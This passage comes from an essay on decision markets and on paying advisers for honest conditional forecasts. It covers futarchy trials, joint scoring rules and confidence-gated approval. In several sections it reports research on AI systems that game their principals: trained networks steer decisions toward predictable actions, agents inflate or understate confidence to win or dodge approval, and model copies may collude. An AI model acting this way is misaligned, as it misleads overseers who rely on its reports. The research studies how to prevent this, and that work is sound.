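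Complexity reduced accuracy about as much as bad incentives did. In an earlier stage with one urn and two traders, the participants who were later paid for both urns had an average error of only 0.138. ElKashef also describes a 2016 experiment by Forsell in which decision markets predicted less accurately than ordinary prediction markets, whether or not the rules rewarded honesty. In *Improving Decisions With Market Information*, a related study of corporate prediction markets, Dianat and Siemroth (2020) found that the theoretically better of two designs led managers to worse decisions until the experimenters told participants how the market was supposed to work.

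*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* simulated three traders that learned by trial and error. The traders led the principal to similarly good decisions under a fixed rule and under a lottery, but the first trader earned much more than the others under the fixed rule.

### A real decision market with a lottery

Scientists have used a decision market with a lottery to choose which published experiments to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), 162 social scientists each received $50 in tokens to bet on whether 41 findings would replicate. The researchers promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the remaining 17. Each of those 17 had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, so the researchers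 multiplied the payments for them by 8.5 to offset the low chance.

Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 10 replicated, compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest. Holzmeister and colleagues call this difference "suggestive evidence" because it doesn't meet their strict threshold for statistical significance. The project didn't run a second market without the random picks, so its results can't show whether the picks made the traders more honest.

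It does show that an organisation can keep a promise to choose at random, which Chen and colleagues doubted. Here a random pick only meant running one more replication, which was worth having anyway.

### How long a false price can last

If other traders quickly correct a false price, a manipulator has to act at the last moment. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) measured the speed of this correction in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, using Manifold, a website where users bet on thousands of questions. They randomly assigned 817 markets to have the price pushed up by five percentage points, pushed down by five points, or left alone. Other traders undid part of each change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with many traders, or with a matching market on another site, were harder to move.

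These were ordinary prediction markets, where anyone who spots a wrong price can expect to profit by correcting it. A decision market gives traders less reason to do so, because they earn nothing for correcting the price of an option that the company then rejects. Other markets also rarely cover a company's internal choices. But Rasooly and Rozzi made small, plausible-looking price changes, and a manipulator may find it much harder to move a price by 30 points. A five-point change would affect only a close decision, where choosing the worse option usually does the company little harm.

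Suspicion of manipulation can do harm even when nobody attempts to manipulate the market. In the laboratory study *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who suspected manipulation relied too little on the prices and chose worse policies.

### Futarchy on the blockchain

Most organisations that have tried futarchy are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which hold their money on a blockchain and normally let token owners vote on how to spend it. MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, has run futarchy markets since November 2023. For each proposal, people trade the organisation's token in two markets, one where trades count only if the proposal passes and one where they count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the average price over the trading period is higher in the first market by a set margin, about 3 per cent in an example from Blockworks'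 *Understanding futarchy on Solana*.

Averaging protects against a last-minute push, but the margin creates a new incentive to distort prices. If everyone agrees that a proposal would raise the token's value by 1 per cent and trades honestly, the proposal will fail because the gain is smaller than the margin. Someone who owns many tokens then has a reason to overpay in the first market so that the organisation adopts a proposal that would benefit it, much like the adviser who exaggerates solar's chances to persuade a reluctant board.

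Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* reports that nine DAOs had made 62 decisions on the platform by early 2025. Trading since the second version opened in May 2024 came to $2.26 million, or about $54,000 per decision. Polymarket, a large prediction market site, handled $835 million in February 2025 alone. Galaxy reports trading volume but does not test whether the markets chose well.

The manipulation theorems don't cover thin trading, because they assume well-informed traders and a market maker who is always willing to trade. Hanson's slides, *Conditional Markets*, list thin markets among the potential problems. MetaDAO has since tried to fix thin trading with a new automated market maker, which sets aside part of each project's trading funds for its decision markets, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. Six projects launched through MetaDAO in that quarter,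 up from one in each of the previous quarters. A proposal on Goverland for GnosisDAO to run its own pilot names Kleros and Velora as organisations that had already adopted futarchy experiments.

In spring 2025, Optimism, which runs a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain, compared futarchy with its usual committee, the Grants Council. The council and a group of forecasters each picked five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The forecasters predicted how much each project's deposits on the Superchain would grow over 84 days if it received a grant, and the five projects with the highest forecasts were picked. Optimism explained beforehand that forecasters would use play money and that the best of them would win real tokens.

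Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 5,898 trades by 430 forecasters, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. Two projects were in both the forecasters' five picks and the council's top five. Deposits in the forecasters' picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's, mainly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth and that missed its top five by one point. The forecasters picked the two projects whose deposits grew most, but also the one that did worst.

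The forecasts were far too high. Those for the five winners totalled $239 million, and Optimism puts the overestimate at about $200 million. The forecast for Rocket Pool, the top-ranked project, was $59 million, but its deposits stayed at zero, apparently because people misunderstood what the measure counted. Optimism suggests that forecasters inflated their predictions because they were using play money and had nothing to lose, and that projects may have tried to win grants for themselves. Othman and Sandholm's theory predicts that traders will exaggerate a project's prospects to get it chosen, but it does not cover bots, a badly understood measure, or traders with a stake in the decision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that people who make proposals can distort token prices in their own favour, so such systems still need human reviewers.

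The comparison with the council is also open to doubt. In reply to Optimism's report, a council member said that the council had received little more than a list of names, although it normally studies detailed plans. Optimism answered that it had advised the council to follow its usual process. The market and the council each made only three picks that the other didn't, which is too few to show which method is better. Uniswap Foundation's *Futarchy Meets Governance* announced a parallel pilot with real money, which was meant to remove at least the problem of play money.

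A follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, examined whether the forecasters' grants had caused any growth. Projects with grants seemed to grow faster, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for their earlier growth. This is unsurprising because, under the contest's rules, forecasters predicted how much a project would grow with a grant but not how much it would grow without one, so a project that was going to grow anyway could win.

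### Does the price show what the decision would cause?

A second market, for growth without a grant, would have supplied the missing comparison. But even if both prices reflect what traders believe, they can mislead if the choice itself reveals something that traders don't know. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection to futarchy with an example about a presidential election, and *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes it with an example about a coin. *Quick proposal futarchy regrantor using manifund please* considers a company that uses a market to decide whether to keep an unpopular chief executive.

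Suppose that sales are equally likely to be good or bad, and that only the board will see the figures before it decides. If the chief executive stays, a share will be worth $120 with good sales and $80 with bad ones. Dismissal would add $5 in either case. Traders expect the board to keep the chief executive 90 per cent of the time if sales are good and only 10 per cent of the time if they are bad. The honest prices are then

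if the chief executive stays: 0.9 × $120 + 0.1 × $80 = $116

if the chief executive goes: 0.1 × $125 + 0.9 × $85 = $89.

The prices make dismissing the chief executive look $27 worse, although it is always $5 better. This happens without anyone lying, because sales are probably good if the chief executive stays, and traders price the shares accordingly.

The problem disappears if the board follows Hanson's advice and commits to following the closing prices, which then settle at $100 and $105. If board members can trade on the sales figures, both prices rise or fall by $20 and the dismissal price stays $5 higher. MetaDAO's markets bind the organisation in this way, but Teschner and colleagues report that principals commonly keep the final say.

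A board that wants to keep its discretion can use Hanson's other remedy, prices that depend on random decisions. It might promise to decide by coin toss with a 5 per cent chance, and otherwise to use its own judgement. The random decisions need their own markets, where bets count only if the coin decides. The prices there are $100 and $105. In markets that also count the board's own decisions, the prices are $115.20 and $89.80, almost as misleading as before. But each bet in the separate markets counts only one time in forty, so the company has to offer forty times the stakes to give traders the same reason to find out more.

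Dynomight accepts that such remedies work but calls them "painful", and few boards would decide at random whether to keep their chief executive. A grants programme could randomise more easily. Each season, Optimism could award one extra grant to a project chosen at random from those that missed the top five, with separate bets that count only for that grant. Over many seasons, comparing the lottery's winners with its losers would also show how much growth a grant causes.

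## Can two competing advisers be made honest where one cannot?

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson proves that a company doesn't need a lottery if it asks two advisers the same questions and pays each for being more accurate than the other. Unlike a company with a single adviser, it can then always build the project it prefers while using payments that don't depend on which outcomes it wants.

Each adviser receives their own score for the project that the company builds, minus the other adviser's score:

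payment = s(own forecast, outcome) − s(other's forecast, outcome).

Here s can be any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. If there are more than two advisers, the company subtracts the average of the others' scores from each adviser's own score. The payments always add up to zero.

Both advisers forecast the same project, so under the Brier score its predictability cancels and leaves

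expected payment = 2 × (other's error)² − 2 × (own error)².

A more predictable project raises both scores equally, so neither adviser gains by steering the company towards it.

### Two advisers who both know the odds

Suppose Carla and Dan both know that solar has a 0.5 chance of profit and wind has 0.25. As before, a single adviser could earn more by claiming that solar's chance was only 0.2, which would lead the company to build wind. If Carla makes that claim and Dan is honest, the company has two forecasts for solar, 0.2 and 0.5. Under Hudson's optimistic-max rule, it believes the more favourable forecast for each project and builds the project that looks best.

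| Carla's forecasts (solar, wind) | Company builds | Carla's expected score | Dan's expected score | Carla's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 (honest) | Solar | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | Solar | 0.320 | 0.500 | −0.180 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | Wind | 0.380 | 0.625 | −0.245 |
| 0.5, 0 | Solar | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

Carla can't stop the company from building solar by understating its chances, because the company believes Dan. She can get wind built by exaggerating its chances, but the company then checks that forecast. Even if the company listened only to Carla and built wind after her false solar forecast, she and Dan would both score 0.625 and she would earn nothing. As the last row shows, she can still understate wind without reducing her pay, so the scheme is only quasi-strictly proper.

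A second adviser wouldn't help if the company paid each of them an ordinary Brier score. If Carla and Dan both gave solar a 0.2 chance, the company would build wind and each would expect 0.625. Either could get solar built by forecasting it honestly, but would then expect only 0.5. If the company instead paid each adviser their own score minus the other's, the one who forecast solar honestly while the other still said 0.2 would expect to gain 0.18, and the other would expect to lose as much.

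In Hudson's medical example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. A system that makes a single prediction is most accurate if it predicts exactly 70 per cent. The patient then gets no extra care, and the prediction is off by 20 points instead of at least 50. Asking for separate predictions with and without extra care doesn't solve this, because the system can predict that extra care would raise the risk above 90 per cent. The unit then withholds the care and never tests that prediction. A rival system with accurate estimates of both risks could predict 20 per cent with extra care, get the patient treated, and win.

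### Why the company builds the best project

An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no adviser can expect to gain by changing only their own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under the optimistic-max rule, the company builds the best project and both advisers forecast it correctly.

The proof is short when there are two advisers. Carla can copy Dan's forecasts and receive zero, so in equilibrium she must expect at least zero. The same is true of Dan, and since the payments add up to zero, both must expect exactly zero.

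Suppose an adviser exaggerates wind's chance to more than 0.5, and the company builds wind. The company looks only at the more favourable forecast, so at least one adviser can forecast wind honestly without changing the decision. That adviser would be more accurate than the other and expect a positive payment, which can't happen in equilibrium. Suppose instead that Dan understates solar. Carla can then forecast solar correctly, get it built and expect a positive payment, so this can't be an equilibrium either. So in any equilibrium, both advisers are honest about solar and the company builds it.

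This argument works for any number of outcomes and any consistent ranking of forecasts, so the company learns more than it could from one adviser who holds shares. Misreporting the earlier gamble as a milder mixture did not reduce the payoff of an adviser with shares, but against an honest rival it would reduce the adviser's payoff by 0.375 under the Brier score. If the company counted solar's extra cost as part of the outcome, it could also require a ten-point lead before building the solar project, and an adviser would gain nothing by exaggerating solar's prospects to reach that threshold.

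The advisers can still be wrong about wind, but only within limits. Suppose wind's true chance is 0.4 and Dan says 0.2. Carla can claim it is just above 0.5, get wind built, and expect to earn about 0.06, because her error is half of Dan's. Under the Brier score, the error in a forecast for an unbuilt project can't exceed the gap between that project's true chance and the best project's. If the company sees forecasts of 0.5 for solar and 0.2 for wind, it can conclude that wind's chance is at most 0.35.

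Hudson also proves that no other symmetric payment works, except that the company may add an amount that depends only on the other advisers' reports. Hudson concludes that AI systems are unlikely to acquire an incentive for honest conditional forecasts by accident, so developers would have to build in the competition.

### Other ways to use two forecasts

If Carla gives wind a 0.6 chance and Dan gives it 0.2, a company that doesn't want to ignore Dan can average their forecasts. Its preferences must satisfy a condition called independence, which holds for anyone who maximizes expected utility. Hudson proves that the guarantee then holds for two advisers but can fail for three. Suppose solar's true chance is 0.7 and wind's is 0.6, and all three advisers forecast wind correctly but give solar no chance. Even if one adviser switched to calling solar certain and wind impossible, the averages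 would be 0.33 for solar and 0.4 for wind. The company would still build wind, so no adviser acting alone could gain by telling the truth about solar. Two of them could gain together, at the third's expense.

The company can also toss a coin to decide which adviser to believe. In equilibrium, it chooses the best project whichever way the coin lands, because both advisers' forecasts favour that project.

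A stronger rule makes honesty about every project the only equilibrium. The company builds a project that the advisers disagree about, if there is one, and otherwise builds the one with the best forecast. But if the advisers' forecasts differ by a thousandth for a hopeless project and agree for the rest, the company has to build the hopeless one.

Lotteries are more practical, and with two advisers they no longer need to include every option. Hudson proves that a principal can draw lots among only the actions it finds acceptable and still get honest forecasts for all of them, without dividing the payments by the odds. The lottery must meet some mild conditions. For example, a better forecast for an action must never remove it from the draw. A hospital could therefore choose at random among several promising treatments without giving one that its advisers expected to be fatal.

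A large number of options is also manageable. A company with 1,000 possible sites can split the list in half, ask what would happen if it continued with each half, and repeat with the better half. It finds the best site in about ten rounds. The company can therefore describe its options in detail, which matters because a vague option such as "build solar" leaves later choices that a forecast could still influence.

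### Training small networks to compete

Hudson tested the scheme on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated principal had random preferences and usually chose the actions that looked best given the forecasts. The forecasting networks learned to maximize a logarithmic score. Their training took account of how each forecast would change the principal's choice, so it reinforced any manipulation that raised the score.

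The first experiment compared ordinary training with two forms of competition. In one, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different forecasts, which competed with each other.

Ordinary training produced the most accurate predictions about the actions the principal took, because the network steered the principal towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off early. Under both forms of competition, accuracy across all actions and the principal's utility kept rising. The differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

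Manipulation made the network's errors worse over time. The less accurate it was about an action, the more it could gain by keeping the principal from taking that action. Training also discouraged forecast corrections that would make the principal more likely to take the action.

The second experiment began with a network that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared the two forms of competition with removing the reward for influencing the principal. Competition between two different forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more completely than removing the reward did, and gave the principal more utility. Its advantage over competition with an identical copy was not statistically significant.

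The identical copies were almost guaranteed to succeed. Their scores are always equal, so changing the principal's choice can't change the difference between them, and training them is nearly the same as training without a reward for manipulation. The version with two different forecasts is a better test. The results stayed much the same when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score or added more competitors. But the networks were tiny, and Hudson built the incentive to manipulate into their training. The experiments show that competition can remove such an incentive, but not how often larger AI systems would acquire one.

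### What if one adviser knows more?

The theorem assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. If Dan knows less than Carla, she can profit by steering the company towards the projects he understands least.

Suppose solar's true chance is 0.8 and wind's is 0.75. Dan is right about solar but gives wind only 0.2. If Carla is honest, the company builds solar and she earns nothing. If she puts wind at 0.81, the company builds wind and she expects

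2 × 0.55² − 2 × 0.06² ≈ 0.60.

These numbers come from Othman and Sandholm's example of a manipulated market, where the rival forecast is an old price that nobody has corrected yet.

An honest mistake can also mislead the company. In the original example, with chances of 0.5 and 0.25, suppose Dan sincerely believes that wind has a 0.6 chance. Under the optimistic-max rule, the company builds wind whatever Carla says about it, and she expects to earn 0.245 for being right. If the company averaged the forecasts, her honest report would get solar built. But she would do better to raise her wind forecast to 0.41, because wind would then have the higher average and she would still expect to earn 0.19.

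Hudson leaves open the problem of advisers who have different information, and suggests that the differences matter less if both advisers are part of the same AI model. Two copies of a model with the same inputs should have nearly the same beliefs. But if each copy expects the other to make the same report, it expects a payment of zero whatever it reports, so the competition gives it no reason to be honest.

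Collusion raises a similar problem. Carla and Dan can't increase their combined pay by lying, since it is always zero, but they lose nothing by agreeing on the same lie. If both would like to work with the turbine supplier, they can both understate solar. Each could earn 0.18 by breaking the agreement once, which may not be worth it if they expect to work together for years.

The guarantee also applies only once the advisers have reached an equilibrium. Until then they may disagree, and a company that had promised to believe the more favourable forecast might be tempted to break its promise. (*Decision-Relevant Predictions* uses the same difference between scores in a procedure where one adviser gives a second opinion on the other's forecast, which a later section describes.)

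### One adviser recommends and the other predicts

Oesterheld has suggested a simpler way to use two advisers. The company gives Carla a share in the result and asks her which project to build. It then asks Dan to forecast how that project will turn out, and pays him according to an ordinary Brier score.

With a 1 per cent share of a $1 million success, Carla expects $2,500 more from solar than from wind, so she recommends solar. Dan would rather forecast wind, where his expected score would be 0.625 instead of 0.5, but the company has already committed to solar by the time he reports, so he does best by forecasting solar honestly. The company gets the best project and a full forecast for it, as it would from Hudson's scheme.

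This works even if Carla and Dan have different information, because neither payment depends on what the other believes. Dan can also look at Carla's recommendation before he makes his forecast. But the company makes its choice without using his knowledge. If he knows that the solar site floods, the company will learn from his forecast that it has chosen badly. If it then changes its mind, Dan influences the decision again, which gives him a reason to exaggerate the risks of unpredictable projects. The same problem arises if he gives his forecasts before Carla makes her recommendation.

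The two can also profit from a secret deal. If Carla recommends wind, she loses $2,500 and Dan gains 0.125 points. If the company pays more than $20,000 a point, Dan can compensate her and still profit. Under Hudson's scheme, no deal can raise their combined pay.

As with any share, the company has to measure its utility afterwards, and Oesterheld's scheme works only if the company wants to maximize expected utility. Hudson's scheme has neither requirement. But Oesterheld's seems safer for a company that can measure its profit and keep to a recommendation, because two advisers rarely know exactly the same things.

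### Can an outsider tell who is better informed?

Both schemes require forecasts, but sometimes people only say what they would do, as when an opposition party criticizes a government's decisions. Voters see how the government's choices turn out, but not how the opposition's alternatives would have turned out. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether voters can still work out who is better informed.

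In the model, either the government or the opposition knows everything the other knows and something more. Both name an option in every period, and voters see both choices and the result of the government's choice. If both sides always name the option they think best, the record may not reveal who knows more, however long it is. Babichenko constructs one case where the government is better informed and one where the opposition is, and both produce the same record.

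Voters can do better if the two sides compete to pass a test. Babichenko studies scoring tests, which give each period a score and pick a winner based on the average. One such test works when both sides choose at the same time. With two options, the period's score is the value of the government's result if the two sides' choices match, and minus that value if they differ. The government wins if the average is zero or higher.

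The government therefore tries to match the opposition, and the opposition tries to avoid a match. Suppose one option is worth 3 and the other 1, with the better option changing at random from period to period. If only the opposition knows which is better, the government can do no better than choose each half the time. The opposition names the worse option, and the government's average score is

½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −1.

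If the government knows which option is better, it can choose that option a quarter of the time and the worse option three-quarters of the time. Its expected score is then zero whatever the opposition does, which is enough to win. Babichenko proves that a version of this test identifies the better-informed side for any number of options, even if the options change over time.

But to pass the test, the government has to choose the better option less often than the worse one. If everyone knows that one option is worth 9 and the other 1, the government picks the better option only one time in ten, and the public gets 1.8 on average instead of 9.

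Other scoring tests can do less damage. But Babichenko proves that with two options, no test that reliably identifies the better-informed side can guarantee the public more than half of the attainable welfare, and a government that chose by coin toss would achieve as much.

The proof uses a safe option and a risky one. Suppose the safe option is always worth 100, while the risky one is worth 1,000,000 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. The government should take the risky option if it has a 1 per cent chance of success, since it is then worth about 10,000 on average, but should take the safe option if the risky one has no chance of success.

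Babichenko first shows that any test that works must create a matching game like the one above, in which the government chooses the risky option with probability

1 ÷ (1 + L).

L depends on the scores for the risky option's two possible results. The test can only average those scores, so L changes linearly with the chance of success, and it can't fall below zero. To get more than about half the attainable welfare when the chance is 1 per cent, L must be below 1 there. Since L must still be at least zero when the chance is 100 per cent, it can be at most about 1.01 when the chance is zero. The government then still takes the hopeless option almost half the time, and the public gets about 51 instead of 100. With more extreme payoffs, the limit on the share of attainable welfare can be brought as close to one half as desired.

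The results are worse if one side responds to the other's choice, as an opposition usually does. Babichenko proves that no scoring test can then reliably identify the better-informed side. Which option is better depends on the prospects of both, but the score can depend only on the result of the one the government chose.

There is an exception if one option has a known, fixed value and the opposition speaks first. The test gives zero whenever the government takes the safe option. When the government takes the risky one, it gains points if the result shows the opposition's advice was wrong and loses points if the result shows the advice was right. A better-informed government can win, but it may have to take a risky option that it knows to be bad to prove that the opposition was wrong to recommend it.

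These limits apply to tests that treat every period alike and look only at choices and results. If voters use the matching test only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the tests become so rare that they have almost no effect on average welfare. In the other periods, voters can reward good results by giving the government a slightly better chance of winning. Babichenko proves that this scheme identifies the better-informed side with a probability as close to one as desired, and in the long run achieves all attainable welfare when both sides choose at the same time.

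Voters can also ask both sides to forecast the result of whatever the government does and favour the side with the smaller average squared error, which is the comparison Hudson's scheme makes under the Brier score. Babichenko therefore recommends asking leaders to predict the consequences of the actions they actually take, and observes that astute politicians often prefer to talk about what would have happened otherwise.

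## What if the adviser has a stake in the decision?

So far the adviser has cared only about pay, but real advisers often care about the decision too. An engineer who recommends solar may hope to run the solar project, and a consultant who recommends wind may own land beside the site. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier shows that a principal can restore honesty by deducting from the adviser's pay whatever the adviser gains from the decision. This requires the principal to know how much the adviser gains and be able to charge for it.

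### Deducting the adviser's gain

In Boutilier's example, the mayor of a small town must hold a ceremony in either the park or a banquet hall, and asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and will get a small kickback if the mayor books the hall. The mayor can check the forecast wherever the ceremony takes place, so the only problem is the kickback.

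Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast is at least 0.5, and pays the forecaster $1,000 times the Brier score. The forecaster also gets a $50 kickback if the hall is booked. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.4 expects $520 from an honest report. Reporting 0.5 lowers the expected payment to $500 but brings in the kickback, for a total of $550. Any forecaster who believes the chance is between 0.34 and 0.5 gains by reporting 0.5.

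Boutilier's remedy, which he calls a compensation rule, is to pay

proper score − adviser's gain from the decision taken.

If the forecaster reports 0.5, the mayor pays $500 − $50 = $450 on average. With the kickback, the forecaster ends up with $500, $20 less than an honest report would earn. Boutilier proves that only payments of this form make honesty a best choice. The energy company could use the same deduction with Othman and Sandholm's rule, since the adviser's total reward would then equal what that rule pays an adviser with no stake.

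The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's cutoff. The mayor only has to promise to deduct from the forecaster's pay whatever the forecaster gains from the venue the town uses. Keeping the cutoff secret while paying an ordinary Brier score works less well, because a forecaster with a rough idea of the cutoff can still gain by exaggerating.

The deduction may discourage the forecaster from taking part. If the kickback is $600, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 expects a score worth $580, and so would owe the mayor $20 on average after the deduction. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.4, and who thinks the mayor will book the hall without a forecast, would rather stay silent and collect $600 than take part and expect $520. The mayor can solve both problems by paying a flat fee of $100 for taking part, because an honest forecaster always expects at least $500 from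 the score.

A cheaper option is to drop the score and pay the forecaster the amount of the kickback if the ceremony is in the park. The forecaster then gets the same amount either way, which removes the reason to lie but gives no reason to be accurate. Boutilier advises consulting people whose interests match the principal's, who have little stake in the decision, or who have to give a forecast as part of their job.

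### What the principal has to know

The mayor also has to know the size of the kickback. If the mayor deducts $40 instead of $50, the forecaster still gains $10 when the mayor books the hall, and will report 0.5 whenever they believe the chance of rain is above 0.43. If the mayor deducts $60, the forecaster prefers the park by $10 and will understate any chance between 0.5 and 0.57.

These lies do limited harm because they change the decision only when the true chance is close to 0.5, where the mayor hardly minds which venue the town uses. Boutilier proves general limits on how far an adviser will misreport and how much the principal can lose. Under a score like Brier's, the size of the lie depends on the square root of the principal's error, so the mayor would have to cut the $10 error to $2.50 to halve the range of beliefs at which the forecaster lies. The mayor can also choose a score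 that penalizes inaccuracy most heavily near the cutoff, since lies elsewhere don't affect the decision.

### An AI agent that wants permission to act

An AI agent may have a stake in the decision too, for instance if its training rewards it for getting approval (a later section discusses such rewards). *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a set-up in which a system acts on an agent's answer if the answer's confidence score is above a threshold, and otherwise sends the answer to a person for review. Some methods calculate the score from the probabilities the agent gave to the words in its answer. Others ask the agent how confident it is, which lets it influence whether the system acts on its answer.

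Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse an agent whose reported confidence both earns a score for accuracy and determines whether it gets approval. The agent believes that its proposed action has a chance p of success, and it reports r. Under the Brier score, it tries to maximize

(value of approval) × (chance of approval at r) − (weight on accuracy) × (r − p)².

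The last part is the agent's expected loss from misreporting, scaled so that each lie loses the agent half as much as in the earlier Brier examples. Only the ratio of the value of approval to the weight on accuracy matters. We call this ratio the prize and assume it is 0.04.

Boutilier's principal would charge the agent for approval. Lovén and Tarkoma assume that this is impossible, because the agent has no money and its developers have already fixed how it is rewarded in training. Their principal can only decide which reports to approve.

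Suppose the principal gains 1 if an approved action succeeds, loses 1.5 if it fails, and gets 0 if it withholds approval. It breaks even when the chance of success is

1.5 ÷ (1 + 1.5) = 0.6.

If the principal follows the obvious rule and approves every report of at least 0.6, an agent that believes 0.45 gains by reporting 0.6, because the misreport costs it 0.15² = 0.0225, which is less than the prize. Every agent with a belief above 0.4 therefore gets approval. If all beliefs are equally common, the principal loses a quarter of what it could have earned.

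The principal should instead put the bar where an agent with a belief of exactly 0.6 would pay as much for exaggerating as approval is worth. Under the Brier score, that is

0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8.

| Agent's belief | Report if the bar is 0.6 | Report if the bar is 0.8 | Principal's expected gain from approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.60 (approved) | 0.45 (refused) | −0.375 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 (approved) | 0.55 (refused) | −0.125 |
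| 0.65 | 0.65 (approved) | 0.80 (approved) | 0.125 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 (approved) | 0.85 (approved) | 0.625 |

Suppose the principal approves only agents that report at least 0.8. An agent that believes 0.55 would lose 0.0625 by claiming 0.8, which is more than approval is worth to it, so it tells the truth and the principal refuses it. An agent that believes 0.65 would lose only 0.0225, so it claims 0.8 and is approved. An agent that believes 0.85 has no need to exaggerate. Every agent with a belief between 0.6 and 0.8 lies, but the principal still approves exactly the agents it would have approved if it could read their beliefs.

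Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the reserve, and prove that one exists for every strictly proper score as long as the prize isn't too large. Its position depends on the score. With the logarithmic score and the same prize, the bar should be at 0.73, and a principal who left it at 0.8 would refuse agents with beliefs between 0.6 and 0.68. The bar doesn't depend on how common good and bad agents are, so the principal doesn't need that data.

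Setting the bar correctly requires knowing the prize. If the prize were really 0.09, a bar at 0.8 would let in every agent with a belief above 0.5. If it were 0.01, only agents with beliefs above 0.7 would get in.

### Why the best rule makes agents exaggerate

The principal wants to approve every agent above 0.6 and none below, so the chance of approval must depend strongly on the report. But proper scores penalize small lies only slightly, so some agents will exaggerate if a slightly higher report improves their chance of approval. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the only approval rules that keep every agent honest are those that don't depend on the report.

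If the chance of approval instead equals the reported confidence, the exaggeration is easier to correct but the decisions are worse. Nearly every agent adds 0.02 to its belief, and the principal can subtract 0.02 to recover that belief. But an agent that believes 0.3 gets approval 32 per cent of the time, and one that believes 0.9 gets refused 8 per cent of the time. If all beliefs are equally common, the principal earns about 0.08 on average, compared with 0.2 when the bar is at 0.8.

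The exaggeration doesn't matter to a principal who only wants to decide whether to approve. If the principal could charge agents for approval, as in Boutilier's scheme, their reports would become honest but its decisions would be no better. But the exaggeration may harm other people who use the reports. A doctor who reads a triage score of 0.8 can't tell whether the system's actual estimate was 0.61 or 0.79. Averaging several such reports doesn't help, because they are all biased in the same direction.

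### How steep the rule must be

With a bar at 0.8, a report of 0.799 gets no chance of approval and a report of 0.8 gets certain approval. Lovén and Tarkoma consider such a cliff impossible to implement, and show that the principal doesn't need one. The chance of approval can rise gradually between 0.6 and 0.8, provided it never exceeds

(r − 0.6)² ÷ 0.04.

If an agent reports 0.7, for example, the chance can be at most 25 per cent. A higher chance would attract agents whose beliefs are below 0.6.

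The rise must also be steep enough near the top. For an agent whose belief is barely above 0.6, raising a report close to 0.8 by another percentage point lowers its accuracy score by about 0.004. Full approval is worth 0.04, so the extra point must raise the chance of approval by at least ten percentage points, or the agent will stop short of 0.8. The critical slope is therefore ten. A rule that gives no approval up to 0.7, then rises linearly to certain approval at 0.8, is just steep enough.

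If the slope is a little too low, the principal loses very little. With a slope of eight and a rule that still keeps out everyone below 0.6, an agent that believes 0.61 reports 0.77 and gets approval 72 per cent of the time. The principal barely gains from approving such an agent, so it loses almost nothing by occasionally refusing. If all beliefs are equally common, it loses about 0.15 per cent of what it could have earned. Near the critical slope, the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall, so a slope of nine would reduce the loss to about an eighth.

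A rule that levels off smoothly at the top can't be exactly right. The last bit of exaggeration would barely raise the agent's chance of approval but would still make its report less accurate, so the agent would stop just below the top. But the principal can round off the corner slightly without losing much.

### When approval is worth too much

An agent can't report more than 1. For an agent that believes 0.6, reporting 1 lowers its expected score by 0.4² = 0.16, so if the prize is larger than 0.16, no bar keeps out every agent with a belief below 0.6. With a prize of 0.25, for instance, any agent with a belief above 0.5 would report 1 if that guaranteed approval.

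The principal can still sort the agents by making approval less certain. It can approve only reports of 1, and only

0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 64 per cent

of the time. Agents below 0.6 then find the lie too expensive, and the principal earns 64 per cent of what it would if it knew everyone's beliefs. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no other rule that keeps out these agents does better, but they don't know whether letting in a few of them would pay. If developers can still change the training, they can avoid the problem by putting more weight on accuracy. The logarithmic score avoids it too, since its penalty for false certainty is infinite.

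The model covers a single decision with two possible outcomes. It scores the agent whether or not the principal approves, so someone has to find out whether a refused action would have worked. Scoring the agent only when it acts can lead to a very different result. Under a Brier score whose best value is zero, an agent that believes the action has a 0.65 chance of working would lose 0.21 on average if it claimed 0.8 and was approved, but nothing if it was refused, so it would understate its confidence.

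*The Confidence Game* (2026) finds another reason for an adviser to understate its confidence when the decision is repeated. In its example, a programmer asks a coding agent how confident it is about each new feature, then decides whether to delegate the work. An agent that expects to fail can report low confidence so that it isn't given the work, and so avoid leaving evidence that it is unreliable. But the language model in the experiments severely overstated its confidence in nearly every situation.

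### Several advisers with private interests

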